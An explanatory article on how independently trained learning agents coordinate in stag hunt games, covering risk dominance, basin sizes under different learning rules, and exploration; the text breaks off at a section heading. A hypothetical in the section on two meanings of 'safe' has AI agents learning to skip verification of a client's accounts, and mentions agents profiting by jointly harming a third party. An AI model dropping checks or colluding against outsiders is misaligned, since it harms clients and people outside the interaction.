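# Do independently trained learning agents coordinate on the outcome that is best and safest for all?

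## What is the coordination problem, and what makes learners independent?

A coordination problem arises when each agent does best by matching what the others do, and more than one way of matching is stable. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is an easy case, since either side works if everyone uses it. In harder cases, one stable outcome is better for everyone, but another is less risky because an agent that tries for the better outcome alone ends up worse off than if it had not tried. Game theorists study these cases with the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose between two actions. Computer scientists took up the game because programs that learn by trial and error alongside each other can settle on the worse outcome even though no conflict of interest prevents the better one.

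### The stag hunt

The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Men hunting a deer know that each must stay at his post, yet any of them will leave to chase a passing hare. Rousseau did not say what a hare or a share of the deer is worth. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) supplied the details that are now standard. A hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what the others do, nobody can catch a deer alone, and a deer is worth much more than a hare. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat. If both row, they get where they want to go, but a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

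Four numbers describe the two-player game. Let h be what each player gets when both hunt the stag, g what a player gets for hunting it alone, c what a player gets for taking the hare while the partner hunts, and m what each gets when both take the hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a generalised stag hunt as any game in which h > c ≥ m > g. In their simplest experiment they set h to 2 and both c and m to 1, and varied g, the payoff of the hunter whom the stag gores because nobody came to help. With g = −2 the game looks like this, player 1's payoff coming first in each cell:

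| | Player 2 hunts the stag | Player 2 takes the hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts the stag** | 2, 2 (h, h) | −2, 1 (g, c) |
| **Player 1 takes the hare** | 1, −2 (c, g) | 1, 1 (m, m) |

Here hunting hare yields a payoff of exactly 1 whatever the partner does. The definition also allows c to be slightly larger than m. Skyrms explains that a player who hunts hare may do slightly better when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares. Some writers reserve the name "assurance game" for that variant. Both versions have the same tension between risk and mutual benefit.

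### Two equilibria, and two ways to rank them

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If the partner hunts, hunting yields 2 and taking the hare yields 1, so hunting is better. If the partner takes the hare, hunting yields −2 and taking the hare yields 1, so taking the hare is better. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to take the hare. If only one player hunts, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because that player would gain 3 by switching to the hare and its partner would gain 1 by joining the hunt. There is a third equilibrium in which both players randomise, but Peysakhovich and Lerer leave it aside because it is so unstable. It requires each player to be exactly indifferent between the two actions, and learning pushes both of them away from that point.

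An equilibrium is a point where learning can stop. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a Nash equilibrium as a point where one more step of improvement by any single agent changes nothing. A single agent improving against a fixed environment has one best value to reach, but several agents improving against one another may have several equilibria with different payoffs. An observer who sees only that the agents have stopped changing can't tell which kind of equilibrium they have reached.

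The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave the two standard ways of ranking equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the table that is hunting together, since 2 is more than 1. Risk dominance asks how well a choice holds up when a player does not know what the partner will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a partner who picks either action with equal chance. Against such a partner:

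- hunting pays ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0 on average;
- taking the hare pays ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

So taking the hare is risk-dominant, and the two rankings disagree.

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, takes a second form of the same test from Harsanyi and Selten. It compares what a player loses at each equilibrium when only that player leaves. The player loses h − c = 1 by leaving the joint hunt and m − g = 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger loss, here the hare equilibrium, is risk-dominant. The two forms are equivalent because (h + g)/2 < (c + m)/2 rearranges to h − c < m − g. Some texts multiply the two players' losses, which in a symmetric game squares the loss at each equilibrium (1 against 9 here) and doesn't change the result.

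Which equilibrium is risk-dominant depends on g, the payoff for hunting alone. With h = 2 and c = m = 1, joint hunting becomes risk-dominant as soon as g rises above 0, and it is then both the best and the safest equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer call joint foraging "the risk-dominant equilibrium" without stating a condition, but their definition of a stag hunt does not guarantee this. A stag hunt is hard in the relevant sense only when g is low enough to make joint foraging risk-dominant.

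Theorists disagree about which ranking a rational player should follow. Harsanyi and Selten at first favoured payoff dominance for the stag hunt, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Skyrms takes neither side, arguing that the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do and that reaching the better equilibrium takes some trust. In the laboratory experiments that Silva reviews, people often start by trying for the stag and drift to the risk-dominant outcome as they repeat the game. But they don't always do so. In two games where the hare was risk-dominant by the same small margin, the share of players choosing stag fell from 64% in the first round to 50% by round 75 in one game, and rose from 81% to 88% in the other. Silva attributes the difference to the wider gap between the payoffs of the two equilibria in the second game. Risk dominance therefore strongly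 influences what people choose but does not determine it. Simple learning programs have no concept of a sensible shared goal, so their behaviour depends more than people's does on the payoffs and their starting points.

### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The coordination problem is different from the prisoner's dilemma, where discussions of cooperation between AI systems often start. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who defects therefore gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Because defecting is better in both cases, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Even if two players reach mutual cooperation, they will not stay there, since each can gain 2 by switching to defection.

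In the notation of the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma differs only in that c is larger than h, so exploiting a cooperative partner gives a higher payoff than joining it. In a stag hunt it gives a lower payoff, so two agents that are already hunting together have no reason to stop, and the only difficulty is reaching that outcome. A remedy for the prisoner's dilemma has to change what the players gain from defecting, while in a stag hunt it may be enough to change what they expect of each other or where they start.

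Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma in which another round follows each round with probability 0.6, so that play lasts 2.5 rounds on average. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 1. Suppose that each player either always defects or uses a "trigger" strategy, cooperating until the other defects and defecting ever after. Over the whole sequence, two trigger players earn an average of 7.5 each and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When a constant defector meets a trigger player, the defector earns 7 and the trigger player 4. This is a stag hunt because the best response to a trigger player is now to play trigger too, which earns 7.5 instead of 7. But a player still needs enough trust in the other to risk cooperating. Against a partner equally likely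 to use either strategy, trigger averages 5.75 and constant defection 6.

When players can base their choices on the history of play, repeating a prisoner's dilemma creates better equilibria than the single game has. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that repeating a stag hunt does not, because its best outcome is already an equilibrium of the single game. They therefore let their agents play many rounds without basing their choices on past moves, so the past affects an agent only through what it has learned.

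### How a program learns to hunt or not

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by reward. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that gives each available action a probability) so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by estimating how the expected reward would change with each of the policy's parameters, then shifting every parameter a little in the direction that increases the expected reward.

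In the stag hunt, each agent needs only one parameter θ, which sets its probability of hunting, x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of its expected reward in θ is x(1 − x)D, where D is the average payoff of hunting with the current partner minus the average payoff of going for the hare. If two untrained agents each hunt half the time, D = 0 − 1 = −1 and the slope is ¼ × (−1) = −0.25, so each agent's first step is, on average, towards the hare. Once both hunt only 40% of the time, the average payoff of hunting is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, and D falls to −1.4. By correctly following its own reward, each agent has made hunting less attractive to the other. Agents that start out hunting often enough move towards the stag instead, and the threshold depends on all four payoffs.

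### Three arrangements that go by the name "independent"

The calculation above assumed two agents learning side by side. Writers also use "independent" for setups that are only loosely similar, so a finding about one setup may not hold for another.

Independent learners, in the usual technical sense, train together in the same game, but each learns from its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. Their reward signals and updates are separate, but they share experience because both take part in every round. Garrido-Merchán shows that this approach assumes a fixed partner. If the partner's policy didn't change, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem, and the best solution would be the best reply to that partner. But the partner is also learning, so the problem changes while the agent is solving it. The standard convergence guarantees no longer apply, and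 stored experience comes from a pair of policies that no longer exists. Peysakhovich and Lerer regard this problem as largely separate from the choice between equilibria, since two learners may converge without difficulty and still both hunt hare, the stag hunt equilibrium with the lower reward.

In self-play, a developer trains a policy against copies of itself. The partner changes exactly as the learner does, so the policy never encounters an agent that behaves differently, except for older copies if the developer keeps them. The developer also controls both players, and can change the reward or learning rule for both at once. Peysakhovich and Lerer are mainly interested in the case where a developer controls only one agent in a group and the others keep learning for their own ends. A remedy that works only if every agent adopts it is of little use in that case.

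Separately trained agents come from different training runs, perhaps at different companies, and first meet after training. Suppose one run of the stag hunt ended with both agents hunting the stag, for 2 each, and another with both taking the hare, for 1 each. Both runs have converged to an equilibrium, but if an agent from the first run plays one from the second, the hunter gets −2 and its partner gets 1. Garrido-Merchán gives a starker example, in which two agents score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. If one run settles on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1", each run achieves a perfect score, but a pair with one agent from each scores 0. Cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, exposes this failure. Average reward within runs cannot reveal it, however many runs are averaged.

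In this last arrangement, unlike the other two, the agents have no shared history. Agents that train together can learn to coordinate without communicating, because each adapts to the other during training. Agents that have never met can rely only on whatever their separate training happened to have in common.

### What "without communication" rules out

Garrido-Merchán describes the restriction as a condition on deployment, meaning that each policy receives only its own input when it acts. That excludes messages before the hunt and a central controller that tells both agents what to do. Read strictly, it also excludes a random signal that both agents can see, which would let them settle on the same action without sending messages. The restriction does not cover all of training. Agents that train together can still learn from each other's past behaviour, and some methods give the learners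 joint information during training and withdraw it afterwards.

How much agents lose by not communicating depends on the penalty for a mismatch, as Garrido-Merchán shows with two rescuers. A victim is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and then picks a door. The pair scores 10 if both pick the right door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could average 6. When the penalty for splitting is −2, rescuers who each follow their own signal average 5.36, so being unable to communicate hardly matters. When it is −20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best the two can do is ignore their signals and always enter the same fixed door, for an average of 0. They still have to settle on that door without talking.

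### Two meanings of "safe"

Papers on the stag hunt commonly call hare the "safe" action, as Peysakhovich and Lerer do throughout, meaning that its payoff does not depend on the partner. "Secure" is more exact, because in AI safety "safe" describes conduct that avoids harm to people or to the purpose of the system. Garrido-Merchán uses "safe" in both senses, once for the low-risk equilibrium that noisy learners fall into, and elsewhere in "safe reinforcement learning", where a filter called a shield blocks any action that could lead the system into a forbidden state.

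Taking the hare is secure only for the player who takes it, and it exposes a partner who is still hunting the stag. In the running example, an agent that abandons a joint hunt gives up 1 in payoff, while its partner's payoff drops from 2 to −2.

The cautious action can be the stag. Suppose two developers each supply an agent, and the two agents together keep a client's accounts. Each agent can verify its entries before acting on them or act at once. If both verify, the accounts are right, the client renews the contract, and each developer earns 2. An agent that acts at once earns its developer a routine fee of 1 whatever the other does. An agent that verifies alone earns its developer −2, because the checks cost money, the work finishes late, and the agent still shares the blame for the other's mistakes. These are the payoffs in the table, with verifying as the stag. Acting at once is careless,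 but it is the secure action. Two agents that start out verifying half the time will, on average, learn to stop verifying.

The example depends on h being larger than c. If an agent could do better by skipping its own checks and relying on the other's, c would exceed h and the developers would face a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust keeps both agents verifying. The example also depends on the client wanting what the developers are paid for. The same four numbers could describe two agents that profit most from jointly harming a third party, in which case the hare would be the better outcome for everyone outside the game.

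## How do risk dominance and basin size decide where learning ends?

In the running example, hunting pays 1 less on average than taking the hare when the partner hunts half the time, and 1 more when the partner always hunts. Somewhere between those two rates, the choices pay the same on average. That break-even rate and the two learners' starting points largely determine which equilibrium they reach.

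### The critical belief

Let y be the probability that the partner hunts. Hunting pays yh + (1 − y)g on average, and taking the hare pays yc + (1 − y)m. The advantage of hunting is therefore

D(y) = y(h − c) − (1 − y)(m − g).

Setting D to zero and solving for y gives the critical belief:

p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g)).

With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, p* is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75, so hunting is better only if the partner hunts more than three times in four. A player who deviates alone loses h − c = 1 at the stag equilibrium and m − g = 3 at the hare equilibrium. So p* is the hare equilibrium's share of the two losses combined, and it is above one half exactly when the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

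Hunting is risk-dominant when p* is below 0.5. Peysakhovich and Lerer reverse this condition in a footnote, where they call hunting risk-dominant when p* is greater than 0.5. But at p* = 0.75, a partner who hunts half the time falls short of the threshold, so the better reply is the hare. The slip doesn't affect their results, which use p* itself.

The payoff for hunting alone, g, can move p* almost anywhere between 0 and 1. With the other three payoffs fixed, p* = (1 − g)/(2 − g), which is 0.5 at g = 0, 0.9 at g = −8 and 0.99 at g = −98. No agent receives g at either equilibrium, and joint hunting always pays twice as much as the hare. But a large enough penalty for hunting alone makes hunting a bad choice unless the partner is very likely to hunt too.

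Making the good equilibrium much better can have little effect on where learning ends. Suppose each player gets an extra 10 whenever its partner hunts, regardless of its own action. Then h becomes 12 and c becomes 11, and the game is still a stag hunt by the general definition. Joint hunting now pays 12 times as much as joint hare, but h − c is still 1, so p* is still 0.75 and the learners behave exactly as before. A larger h helps only if c does not rise with it. With c and m both at 1 and g at −2, h must exceed 4 before hunting becomes risk-dominant. By contrast, the human players in the experiments that Silva reviews seemed to respond to the gap between the equilibria even when risk dominance was held constant.

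### Starting points that settle the result

Consider any learning rule that raises an agent's probability of hunting the stag when hunting currently has the higher average payoff, and lowers it when the hare does. If both agents' probabilities start above 0.75, each hunts often enough to make hunting the better choice for the other, so both probabilities rise. This further increases the advantage of hunting, and the pair ends at the stag. If both start below 0.75, both probabilities fall and the pair ends at the hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer give this argument for agents that hold beliefs about each other and best respond to them, but it also applies to agents that only adjust probabilities.

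The outcome is uncertain when one agent starts above the 75% threshold and the other below it. If player 1 hunts stag 95% of the time and player 2 half the time, player 1 starts to hunt stag less because its partner is unreliable, while player 2 starts to hunt it more because its partner is reliable. If player 2 rises above 75% before player 1 falls below it, both end up hunting stag. If player 1 crosses first, both end up hunting hare. Which of them crosses first depends on the learning rule.

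This lets us bound the chance of reaching the good outcome, stag, without knowing more about how the agents learn. If x and y are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, both start above p* with probability (1 − p*)² and both start below it with probability p*². The chance of ending at stag therefore lies between (1 − p*)² and 1 − p*². The table shows both bounds as g falls, with h = 2 and c = m = 1.

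| g | p* | Lowest chance of the stag | Highest chance of the stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.438 |
| −8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| −98 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove the upper bound for policy gradient in their Theorem 1, but they write it in terms of a quantity ε. In the notation used here, they assume that h − c = ε(m − g) for some ε between 0 and 1, so ε is the loss from abandoning a joint hunt divided by the loss from hunting alone. The critical belief is then p* = 1/(1 + ε). Their bound is (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²), which equals 1 − 1/(1 + ε)², or 1 − p*². In the running example, ε is 1/3 and the bound is 7/16, shown as 0.438 in the table. The condition that ε is less than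 1 is equivalent to the hare being risk-dominant.

One sentence in their proof is too strong. It makes success depend on both hunting probabilities rising at the start, but a pair can still learn to hunt the stag if one probability falls at first. The calculation that follows uses the weaker condition that at least one of them rises, which is correct for an upper bound.

The bound is also far above the true figure for the rule in the proof, gradient ascent directly on the probabilities. Under that rule, x changes at a rate proportional to y − p*, and y at a rate proportional to x − p*. The sum of x − p* and y − p* grows in magnitude over time while the difference between them shrinks, so the pair reaches the stag if the sum starts positive, which means x + y starts above 2p*. When p* is at least one half, these starting points form a triangle in the corner of the unit square with area 2(1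 − p*)², which is 0.125 for the running payoffs.

The triangle's area determines how many times training must be restarted, on average, to find the stag. Tang and colleagues conclude that this number must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. But the area is 2ε²/(1 + ε)², so for small ε the number grows faster, in proportion to 1/ε². In the harshest game they test, with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −100, their bound implies that at most about 2% of runs reach the stag. The exact share for gradient ascent on the probabilities is about 0.02%, or one run in 5,200. Tang and colleagues also tried PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on this and three milder games, and it rarely reached the stag.

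### An exact boundary

For one important rule it's possible to work out the whole boundary between the two basins, including the curved part where one agent starts above p* and the other below. The rule is replicator dynamics, which began as a model of evolving populations. An action's probability grows at a rate equal to the probability itself times the amount by which the action's payoff exceeds the agent's current average. With two actions this becomes

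dx/dt = x(1 − x)D(y), and dy/dt = y(1 − y)D(x).

The factor x(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.5 and zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so an agent that almost always picks the same action changes slowly.

A reinforcement learner also follows replicator dynamics if it uses natural policy gradient with very small steps and knows its expected rewards exactly. Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the distribution of actions changes, whereas ordinary gradient ascent uses how far the parameters move. To do so, natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. The slope with respect to x is 1/x when the agent hunts and −1/(1 − x) when it takes the hare, so the average square is x(1/x²) + (1 − x)/(1 − x)² = 1/(x(1 − x)). The ordinary gradient of the expected reward in x is D(y), and dividing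 it by the Fisher information gives x(1 − x)D(y), which is the replicator equation. Using the logistic parameter θ instead of x gives the same equation, because natural gradient does not depend on the policy's parametrisation.

To find the boundary, divide one replicator equation by the other and separate the variables. Time drops out, and integrating shows that the quantity

[−p* ln x − (1 − p*) ln(1 − x)] − [−p* ln y − (1 − p*) ln(1 − y)]

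stays constant throughout learning. Each bracket is a cross-entropy, a measure of how badly an agent's current policy matches the mixed equilibrium, where both agents hunt with probability p*. Both agents may move a long way, but the difference between their two cross-entropies never changes. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions of Attraction*, prove a general version of this for networks of coordination games.

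The difference is zero at the mixed equilibrium, so any path that ends there must have started with a difference of zero. Paths with zero difference lie either on the diagonal x = y, where the agents move away from the mixed equilibrium, or on a curve that slopes down through (p*, p*) and separates the two basins. Panageas and Piliouras show that learning always converges and that the set of starting points leading to an unstable equilibrium such as this one has zero area, so almost every pair ends at the stag or hare equilibrium.

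They work out the areas for a stag hunt with h = 5, g = 0, c = 4 and m = 2. Here p* = 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3, and the boundary satisfies x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y). Removing the diagonal solution leaves

y = ½(1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²)).

The area above this curve is (18 − 2π√3)/27, or about 0.264, so if the starting probabilities are uniformly random, the pair reaches the stag outcome about 26% of the time. This is within the general bounds for p* = 2/3, which are 0.111 and 0.556.

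The paper's text gives 2/3 as the probability of taking the hare in the mixed equilibrium, an error that could lead a careless reader to reverse the result. Given the payoffs, 2/3 is actually the probability of hunting the stag. Against a partner who hunts the stag that often, the stag yields an expected 10/3, and the hare yields 8/3 + 2/3, also 10/3. The boundary formula and the areas use the correct value.

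The same calculation for the payoffs in the running example, where p* is 0.75, gives a stag basin of 3/4 − 3π/16, about 0.161. Lowering g from −1 to −2 therefore cuts the chance of the good outcome from 26% to 16% under this rule.

Panageas and Piliouras also observe that the learners' paths stay the same if one subtracts 4 from the payoffs a player gets when its partner hunts stag. The stag equilibrium then pays each player 1 and the hare equilibrium pays each 2, so hare is now better for both. The learners still reach it 74% of the time. The best achievable total payoff is only 1.15 times their average total, compared with 1.79 times in the original stag hunt. The learners reach the best outcome more often in the altered game only because it has the larger basin there.

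Other reassuring averages in this literature need the same check. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* that gradient learners average at least half the best possible total payoff in a class of two-action games. No such guarantee can cover every stag hunt, because in the version above with h = 12 and c = 11, gradient ascent on the probabilities reaches the stag from one in eight starting points, so each player averages about 2.4 out of a possible 12.

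### The rule, its parameters and its speed

In the running example, the stag basin has size 0.125 under ordinary gradient ascent on the probabilities and 0.161 under natural gradient, with the same payoffs. The table adds two other rules, again for uniformly random starts and p* = 0.75.

| Learning rule | Rate of change of x | Share of starts that end at the stag |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the partner | 1 − x if y > p*, −x if y < p* | 0.083 |
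| Gradient ascent on the probability x | D(y) | 0.125 |
| Replicator dynamics (natural gradient) | x(1 − x)D(y) | 0.161 |
| Gradient ascent on the logistic parameter θ | x²(1 − x)²D(y) | about 0.20 |

The last row shows the learner from the previous section, which follows the ordinary gradient in θ. The factor x(1 − x) appears twice in the rate at which x changes, once from the slope of the reward and once from the conversion from θ back to x. The stag's share for this learner, found by numerical integration, is about 20%, compared with 12.5% for the learner that adjusts x directly. Both use the same method on the same game, so the difference comes only from how the programmer wrote down the probability of hunting.

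The same starting point can lead to different outcomes under different learning rules. In one example, player 1 starts by hunting stag 95% of the time and player 2 half the time. Under gradient ascent on the probabilities, player 1's probability of hunting stag initially falls at a rate of 1, while player 2's rises at 0.8. Player 1 is also closer to the threshold, so it crosses first and both players end up hunting hare. Under replicator dynamics, player 1's probability falls at only about 0.05 because it is close to certainty, while player 2's rises at 0.2. Player 2 therefore reaches the threshold before player 1 falls below it, and both end up hunting stag.

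When p* is below one half, the advantage reverses. The agent nearer to certainty is then usually the one leaning towards the hare, so the same slowness near the edges favours the hare. This fits a theorem by Sakos and colleagues for symmetric potential games with two players and two actions. They show that gradient ascent on the probabilities reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often than replicator dynamics if and only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. So neither rule is better in general. In the hard stag hunts, the replicator reaches the stag more often than the gradient rule, but it still ends at the hare most of the time.

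Learning rates matter too. Suppose both agents use gradient ascent on the probabilities, but player 1's learning rate is a quarter of player 2's. From the same start, at 95% and 50%, they now reach the stag equilibrium. A developer who tunes one agent's learning rate for an unrelated reason may therefore change which equilibrium the pair finds.

### The starting distribution

All of these shares are calculated as if every pair of starting probabilities were equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras choose this uniform distribution to express ignorance of the agents' initial beliefs, and note that their method works for any other distribution. Tang and colleagues say that random initialisation is standard in reinforcement learning. That is true of a network's weights, but random weights don't usually produce uniformly random action probabilities.

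A policy whose parameter θ starts near zero hunts stag about half the time, so two such agents start near the centre of the square. If p* is clearly above one half, both start below it and converge on hare under every rule in the table, so the chance of stag is close to zero instead of 8% or 20%. If p* is clearly below one half, they converge on stag just as reliably. Agents that start by choosing at random face the partner that the test for risk dominance assumes, so risk dominance almost completely decides where they end up.

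More variable starts weaken this effect only slightly. If each θ comes from a standard normal distribution, an agent needs a value above about 1.1 to hunt more than 75% of the time. Both agents start above that value in just under 2% of runs, and both start below it in about 75%. A developer who can start both agents above p*, for instance by first training them to imitate hunters, needs no other remedy as long as the updates follow their averages. Real updates come from sampled actions, and their noise can move a pair across the boundary, especially if the agents never stop exploring.

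Self-play changes the starting points differently, by keeping x and y equal. The pair can therefore move only along the diagonal, and the curved boundary no longer matters. As long as the policy treats its copy as a fixed partner, it goes to the stag if it starts above p* and to the hare if it starts below, whatever the learning rule, so a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 1 − p*, or 25% in the running example. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) gives the equivalent result for a single large population in which everyone plays everyone else: in symmetric games with two actions, best response and replicator dynamics have identical basins. This independence from the learning rule holds only when the players share one policy or one population, but some papers infer from it that how agents learn has no effect on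 which equilibrium they reach in a two-action game.

### Actions that no equilibrium uses

With three or more actions the learning rule matters even in a single population, and it can matter enormously. Golman and Page construct a stag hunt with four actions to show this:

- taking the hare pays 2 whatever the partner does;
- hunting the stag pays N + 1 against another hunter and 1 against anyone else;
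- a predatory action pays N² against a naive partner and 0 otherwise;
- a naive action loses N² to a predator and pays 0 otherwise.

The number N sets the stakes. A sensible player never chooses the naive action, because taking the hare always gives a higher payoff. Without naive players the predator earns nothing, so the only stable equilibria are the familiar two, in which everyone hunts the stag or everyone takes the hare.

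Let N be 10 and let a quarter of the population start with each action. The payoffs are 2 for the hare, 3.5 for the stag, 25 for the predatory action and −25 for the naive action. Under best response, agents that revise their choice all switch to predation, and the other three groups shrink in proportion. As the naive players disappear, the payoff to predation falls. When it reaches 2, only 2% of the population still hunts the stag, for a payoff of 1.2. The hare is now the best response, and the population moves to it permanently.

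Under replicator dynamics, an action spreads when its payoff is above the population average, even if another action does better. The average here is about 1.4 because the predators' gains and their victims' losses cancel out. The stag's payoff of 3.5 is well above that, so hunting it spreads from the beginning and the population ends at the stag. As N increases, the set of starting points from which best response and replicator dynamics reach the same equilibrium shrinks towards nothing, with best response almost always leading to the hare and replicator dynamics almost always to the stag.

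Replicator-like learners are not generally better at finding good outcomes. Golman and Page also construct a three-action game in which best response almost always reaches an equilibrium with a payoff of 2, while the replicator almost always reaches one with a payoff of 1. They chose the payoffs in both games to produce an extreme result, and they acknowledge that the three-action games are unlikely to arise in practice. In another three-action game, which earlier researchers had used in experiments with people, the two rules lead to different outcomes from only a small share of starting points.

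More realistic games might offer several ways to cooperate. In *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009), agents choose between hunting hare and hunting one of several kinds of stag, and a stag hunt succeeds only to the extent that others choose the same kind. With at least two kinds of stag, every starting point that leads to a given stag under best response also leads there under replicator dynamics, and some other starting points lead there only under replicator dynamics. This is again because, under replicator dynamics, a partly successful attempt to cooperate can spread before it becomes the best available choice.

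But having many options makes it harder to agree on one. In Golman and Page's example, hunting hare has a payoff of 3, and hunting a stag has a payoff of 1 plus 5 times the share of the population hunting that stag. Under best response, the population ends up hunting hare whenever no single stag starts with more than 40% of the population. This is true of 32% of starting points with two kinds of stag, 49% with four and 94% with ten. Golman and Page prove that if the hare's payoff is more than 3 times that of a failed stag hunt, its basin eventually fills almost the whole space as the number of stags grows, under both best response and replicator dynamics. Fixing a flawed option can also prevent cooperation. Under replicator dynamics, making one more stag immune to predators can raise the population's average payoff enough to stop the share hunting any stag from growing, so some starting points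 that led to cooperation then lead to the hare.

Agents from different developers may not share a learning rule. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* examines a population that combines two rules, replicator dynamics and imitation of the best performer, using one most of the time and the other occasionally. In a specific class of coordination games, even a little use of the second rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches.

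## How does exploration change which equilibrium survives?

So far the starting point and the learning rule have determined the outcome, because the agents only followed average payoffs. Agents that learn by trial and error must also explore, sometimes trying an action that currently looks worse, because otherwise they would never notice if it became better. In a stag hunt, each exploratory action also changes what the partner experiences, and enough of them can push a pair out of an equilibrium it had already reached. Whether the stag or the hare equilibrium survives depends on when the agents explore and what prompts them to.

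### Rare mistakes at a constant rate

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, treat exploration as rare mistakes. Players shift towards whichever action is currently doing better, but occasionally one switches at random. Suppose ten players have the running payoffs, so that p* is 0.75, and each responds to the share of the group that hunted in the last round. If everyone takes the hare, eight players must switch by mistake in the same round to make hunting worthwhile, because more than 7.5 of the ten must hunt. If everyone hunts, three mistakes are enough to make taking the hare the better choice, because seven hunters out of ten is below the threshold.

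Let ε be the probability that a player takes the action it did not intend. Leaving the stag equilibrium takes three simultaneous slips, which have a probability roughly proportional to ε³. Leaving the hare equilibrium takes eight, which have a probability roughly proportional to ε⁸. When ε is 0.01, the group leaves the stag equilibrium about once in 8,800 rounds and the hare equilibrium about once in 200 trillion. In the long run, it spends only about four in every hundred billion rounds at the stag equilibrium, even if everyone hunted stag at the start. That share falls in proportion to ε⁵ as ε shrinks. The hare equilibrium is therefore stochastically stable, meaning that its long-run probability stays above zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare, and the stag equilibrium is not.

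For a group of N players the two counts are roughly p*N and (1 − p*)N, so the first is larger when p* is above one half. This is why Kandori, Mailath and Rob find that the risk-dominant equilibrium survives in symmetric games with two actions. Without mistakes, a larger basin only made the hare equilibrium a more likely destination, but with mistakes, the group spends nearly all of the long run in the equilibrium with the larger basin, even if the difference is slight. Kandori and colleagues also show that the payoff-dominant equilibrium survives when both actions have the same security level, which is the worst payoff an action can bring. This second result doesn't apply to the stag hunt, because the worst payoff is g for hunting stag and m for hunting hare, and m > g by definition.

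The economist Peyton Young published a similar result in the same year, for players who respond to an incomplete sample of others' past actions. His version is closer to a pair of learning programs, which draw on a memory of past play rather than a large population. Suppose two learners each remember their partner's last 20 actions and respond to how often the partner hunted. A hunter switches to the hare if its partner slips and takes the hare six times in that window, but a learner taking the hare needs to see at least 16 hunts before it switches to hunting.

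Young's theorem also covers games with more than two stable outcomes. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The probability of each transition between states scales as a power of ε, and the exponent is the transition's resistance. Each state's score is the lowest total resistance of any set of transitions that leads to it from every other state. The states with the lowest score are the stochastically stable ones. In the ten-player example, the score is 3 for the hare and 8 for the stag.

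### How long is the long run?

Glenn Ellison objected in 1993 that the wait can be too long to matter. Raising g to 0.5 lowers p* to one third and makes the stag risk-dominant, so the theory predicts the stag in the long run. But ten players who start at the hare still need four simultaneous slips to leave it, which takes about 500,000 rounds at ε = 0.01. A hundred players need 34 slips and wait more than 10⁴¹ rounds on average, so in practice they stay at the hare.

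Ellison also found that the wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium can be short when players interact only with their neighbours. If the hundred players stand on a circle and each replies to the two next to it, one hunting neighbour is a share of one half. That is above the threshold of one third, so two adjacent hunters are enough to start a run that grows by one player at each end every round. Two neighbours slip together about once in 100 rounds. When p* is 0.75, taking the hare is risk-dominant and spreads by the same mechanism, because a single neighbour taking the hare makes hunting a bad choice.

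### Mistakes that depend on the situation

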